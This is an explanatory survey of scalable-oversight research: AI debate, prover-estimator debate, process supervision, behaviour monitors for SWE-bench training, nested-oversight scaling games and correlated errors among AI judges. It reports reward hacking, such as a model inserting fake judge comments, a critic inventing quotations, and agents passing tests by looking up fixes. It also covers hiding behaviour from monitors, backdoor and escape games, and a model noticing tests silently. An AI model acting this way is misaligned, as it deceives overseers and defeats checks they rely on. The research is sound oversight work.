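*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed *debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The method assumes that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one when the opponent is equally capable.

For example, suppose a judge must decide whether White can force a win from some position in a board game, with 10 legal moves at each of the next 40 turns. There are $10^{40}$ ways to continue, far too many for the judge to examine. But if one debater plays White, the other plays Black and both play perfectly, White will win if and only if a forced win exists, so the judge only has to look at the final board.

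Irving and colleagues generalised this to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and computer scientists believe it is much larger. Their experiment used only images of handwritten digits, and they described debates held in ordinary language as a proposal.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about software might go. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a library, and says that the installed version behaves differently from the library's documentation. The human judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

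### When neither side can find the flaw

Debate can fail if a dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to answer. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose Alice claims that a program works and splits that claim into 20 smaller ones, one for each function. One of them is false, but neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, can tell which. If Bob must choose one to attack, he will pick the false one only 5% of the time, so Alice will usually win.

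Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this by changing the roles. Alice, the *prover*, still splits the problem into claims, but Bob, the *estimator*, only assigns a probability to each one. Alice then chooses one probability and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

Suppose 19 of 20 claims are true, and Bob gives each of the 20 a 95% chance of being true. In a simplified scoring, Alice gains 5 points by saying "too low" about a true claim and loses 95 by saying it about the false one, so on average she gains nothing. Bob's estimates still suggest that the program doesn't work, because 20 independent claims that are each 95% likely are all true only 36% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computing than she does.

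But an honest Alice can lose in the same way if her argument needs all 20 claims to be certain. The guarantee that she can win therefore requires a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. For a program, that might mean supplying overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one matters little. If no stable argument exists, the method rejects the work even when it is good. A July 2026 version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

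The theory also suggests that debate could save a lot of human time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates how much of a debate a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, and finds that very little can be enough. But these results assume that the judge is right about whatever it inspects and that the debaters argue as well as they can, and neither assumption is safe for real judges and trained models.

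### Debate in experiments

In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but the results were less consistent when the judge could see everything. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people with no expert knowledge. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again.

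After a debate, people's share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison favours debate, but guessing after the debate would also have raised accuracy from 41% to about 50%. The five human experiments had only about 100 people each, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Weighted voting among several human judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

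Debate helped AI judges less consistently. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues take these mixed results as a warning against fully automated oversight in high-stakes settings.

Debate may be more useful for training than for single decisions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

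When the judge saw only the solution, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model had learned, among other tricks, to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. Almost all of its solutions contained such comments by 60% of the way through training.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

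Debate only moved some of the hacking to the critic. In early trials, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, which also kept it from explaining subtle errors fully. They expect critics to learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. Under one version of its instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for opposing them, and by late in training it rarely conceded.

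With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply restored its accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. Debate training was also slower, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver.

### Splitting the work and judging the process

Overseers can also divide work that is too large to judge as a whole. To check a summary of a long book, a person might compare each chapter's summary with the chapter, then compare the final summary with the chapter summaries. *Iterated amplification* uses this idea in training. It builds a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains.

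This works only if the whole is sound whenever its parts are. Every chapter summary could be accurate even if none mentioned that chapter 9 contradicts chapter 2. The parts also have to be easier to judge than the whole, and a dishonest debater avoids producing such parts by obfuscating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes splitting only what is in dispute. Models that disagree work together to reduce their disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can verify.

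A checker can also judge how the agent reached its result. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), research on *process supervision* has shown that rewarding sound intermediate steps in mathematics can work better than rewarding only the final answer. This method assumes that the record accurately shows what the agent did and that the checker can recognise a bad process.

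A model can take a shortcut even when every step is correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives the example of a model that solves a science problem by bisection, repeatedly halving a range of numbers until it closes in on the answer, without doing any of the analysis the problem was meant to test. When the researchers used a step checker to look for such shortcuts, only about 42% of its alarms were right. As with copied bug fixes, whether the shortcut matters depends on what the principal wants.

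### Checks that change with the agent

Alibaba's Qwen team, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), asks three things of a check used in training. It must be cheap enough to use at scale, faithful to what the user wants, and robust when an agent trains against it. The team argues that common checks meet only two of these demands:

| Check | Cheap at scale | Faithful to intent | Robust under optimisation |
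|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Yes | No | Mostly |
| AI judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

These ratings are generous. Agents often exploit automated tests, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more wrong answers after models were trained to win human approval. A tight deadline can also make human review less faithful and less robust.

The Qwen team tried to make tests more reliable in two ways. An AI judge rejected training tasks with unclear instructions or with tests that didn't match the instructions. Training on the remaining tasks raised scores on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. The team also built a *behaviour monitor*, which reads the record of each attempt and reduces the reward if the agent has, for example, looked up the original fix.

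The monitor had a large effect. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed by a route the monitor flagged fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. (The paper's introduction credits the task filter as well, but the detailed comparison is between training with and without the monitor.)

The total pass rate, counting both clean and hacked passes, fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model that cheated more. The rise in clean passes suggests that penalising shortcuts led the model to learn more about solving the problems, since removing hacked passes alone would not have added clean ones.

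However, the team counted hacks with the same monitor it had used in training. A shortcut the monitor missed would count as a clean pass, so the true hacking rate is probably above 0.56%. Training against a monitor can also teach an agent to conceal the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.

After each stage of training, an AI reviewer examined a sample of recent attempts, and the team added any recurring shortcut to the monitor's list. The paper concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as agents become more capable. That fits the experience of developers who block one exploit and find another, but the experiment compared an updated monitor with no monitor, so it doesn't show how quickly an unchanged monitor would have failed. The conclusion also doesn't apply in the same way to a proof checker, which can keep the same rules however capable the agent becomes.

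Repeatedly improving a check takes a lot of work, and an update can make it worse. To judge large programs written from scratch, the Qwen team used an AI evaluator that inspected and ran the code. Early versions often read the code without running it, repaired the program's bugs before grading it, or gave reasons to disregard failed tests. Over four revisions of its instructions, the evaluator's rate of picking the best of up to four programs rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth version with more detailed rules scored 59.6%. The team needed a set of programs with known test results to evaluate each revision, and couldn't otherwise have known that the fifth version was worse.

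A better check also isn't always the cheapest way to improve an agent. A model trained on about 9,100 programs chosen by the evaluator scored 23.5 on a benchmark, compared with 21.6 for one trained on the same number chosen at random. But a model trained on all 19,050 programs, without the evaluator, scored 24.8. Training on the full set took longer, though the developer had already paid to generate the programs.

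### How oversight changes as the gap widens

All these methods give a weaker overseer some help, but an agent can become too capable for the help to be enough. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this with four games between an overseer, the *Guard*, and a model trying to defeat oversight, the *Houdini*.

The researchers rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in 11. Each model had a general rating, based on how often people preferred its answers to those of other chatbots, and separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini in each game. The researchers could then estimate how general ability affects performance in each role.

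They used these estimates to study *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the risk of failure builds up as it does in a long chain of delegation. The following are their estimates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps:

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
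|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate appears to work much better than the other games, but a judge who tosses a coin succeeds half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so the success rates aren't comparable. Success generally declines further as the gap grows, and in debate it approaches 50%, where the judge contributes nothing.

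The results for better overseers are more encouraging. In three of the games, the Guard's skill rose faster with general ability than the Houdini's did. The exception was Backdoor Code, where stronger models were more likely to produce a working backdoor but no better at hiding one.

These percentages don't measure the chance that oversight of a real system would fail. The games are simple, the researchers had told the models to deceive, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Real overseers can also use tools, for example to run the code. The study's more useful lesson is that a method that works across a small gap needs a new test before a principal relies on it across a large one.

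### Whether several checkers are better than one

Adding an AI checker helps only if it catches faults that the others miss. Suppose each of three AI checkers misses 20% of faults, and a person looks at anything that at least one of them flags. If their misses are independent, only $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of faults go unflagged. If they all miss the same faults, 20% go unflagged, the same as with one checker.

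Most cases will lie in between. Suppose each AI checker misses 20% of faults, made up of 10% that no AI checker can detect and 10% that it misses independently of the others. Three checkers together then miss about 10.1%, and a hundred would still miss 10%. Adding a person to the three who misses 40% of faults, independently of the AI checkers, would reduce the figure to about 4%. The person would help much more than a fourth AI checker, despite missing twice as many faults as each AI checker does.

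More checkers also raise more false alarms. If each one wrongly flags 5% of good work and these errors are independent, three of them together will flag about 14% of it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much AI judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. If $\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is

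$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}.$$

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap.

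Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on about 29 of them. A principal who asked a person to review only the cases where AI judges disagreed would miss these errors.

Deciding what a sentence implies is different from looking for bugs, and some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share. But other studies support the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that errors were more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Using a newer model as the checker may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch with another model.

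Changing the type of judge doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of judge and found that they shared nearly all of their confident errors. Judges can also err towards acceptance. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were acceptances of wrong answers. A principal would do better to combine an AI judge with a check that works differently, such as a test the principal runs itself.

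### Reading a model's internal activity

Critics, judges and behaviour monitors depend on what an agent writes or does. That may become less informative as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

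Researchers at Anthropic have therefore built tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training two copies of a model together. One copy describes a pattern of internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the pattern from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain much of the information in the original pattern.

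In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. This matters for checks that rely on test results, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, and doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so the researchers used other methods to confirm their findings.

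Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in the monitors it runs on its products, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

### Who checks the checker

A principal could ask another AI system to check the AI checker, but that system would need checking too. The chain of checks has to end in something the principal can trust without another AI check, such as a proof checker, a test whose result anyone can confirm, or a person's judgement.

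The principal can test a checker by giving it work with known faults, as Litvak did with AI peer reviewers. But somebody has to decide what counts as a fault, and the test covers only the kinds that person thought to include. To look for other kinds, the principal can have people examine a random sample of the work that all the AI checkers accepted.

People also have to judge whether the work should exist in its current form. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* found that when people and AI reviewed the same AI-written instruction file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed in 109 of 139 cases. The AI reviewers could tell whether a rule was well formed, but not whether the project needed it. That depends on what the principal wants, which may not be in the file.

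Debate can reduce a person's task to answering a narrow question, such as which version of a library is installed. But the answer settles the dispute only if both sides accept the same standard for good work. If they disagree about whether an instruction is worth having, or how much risk to accept from a faulty one, the debaters can set out the consequences, but the principal has to choose.
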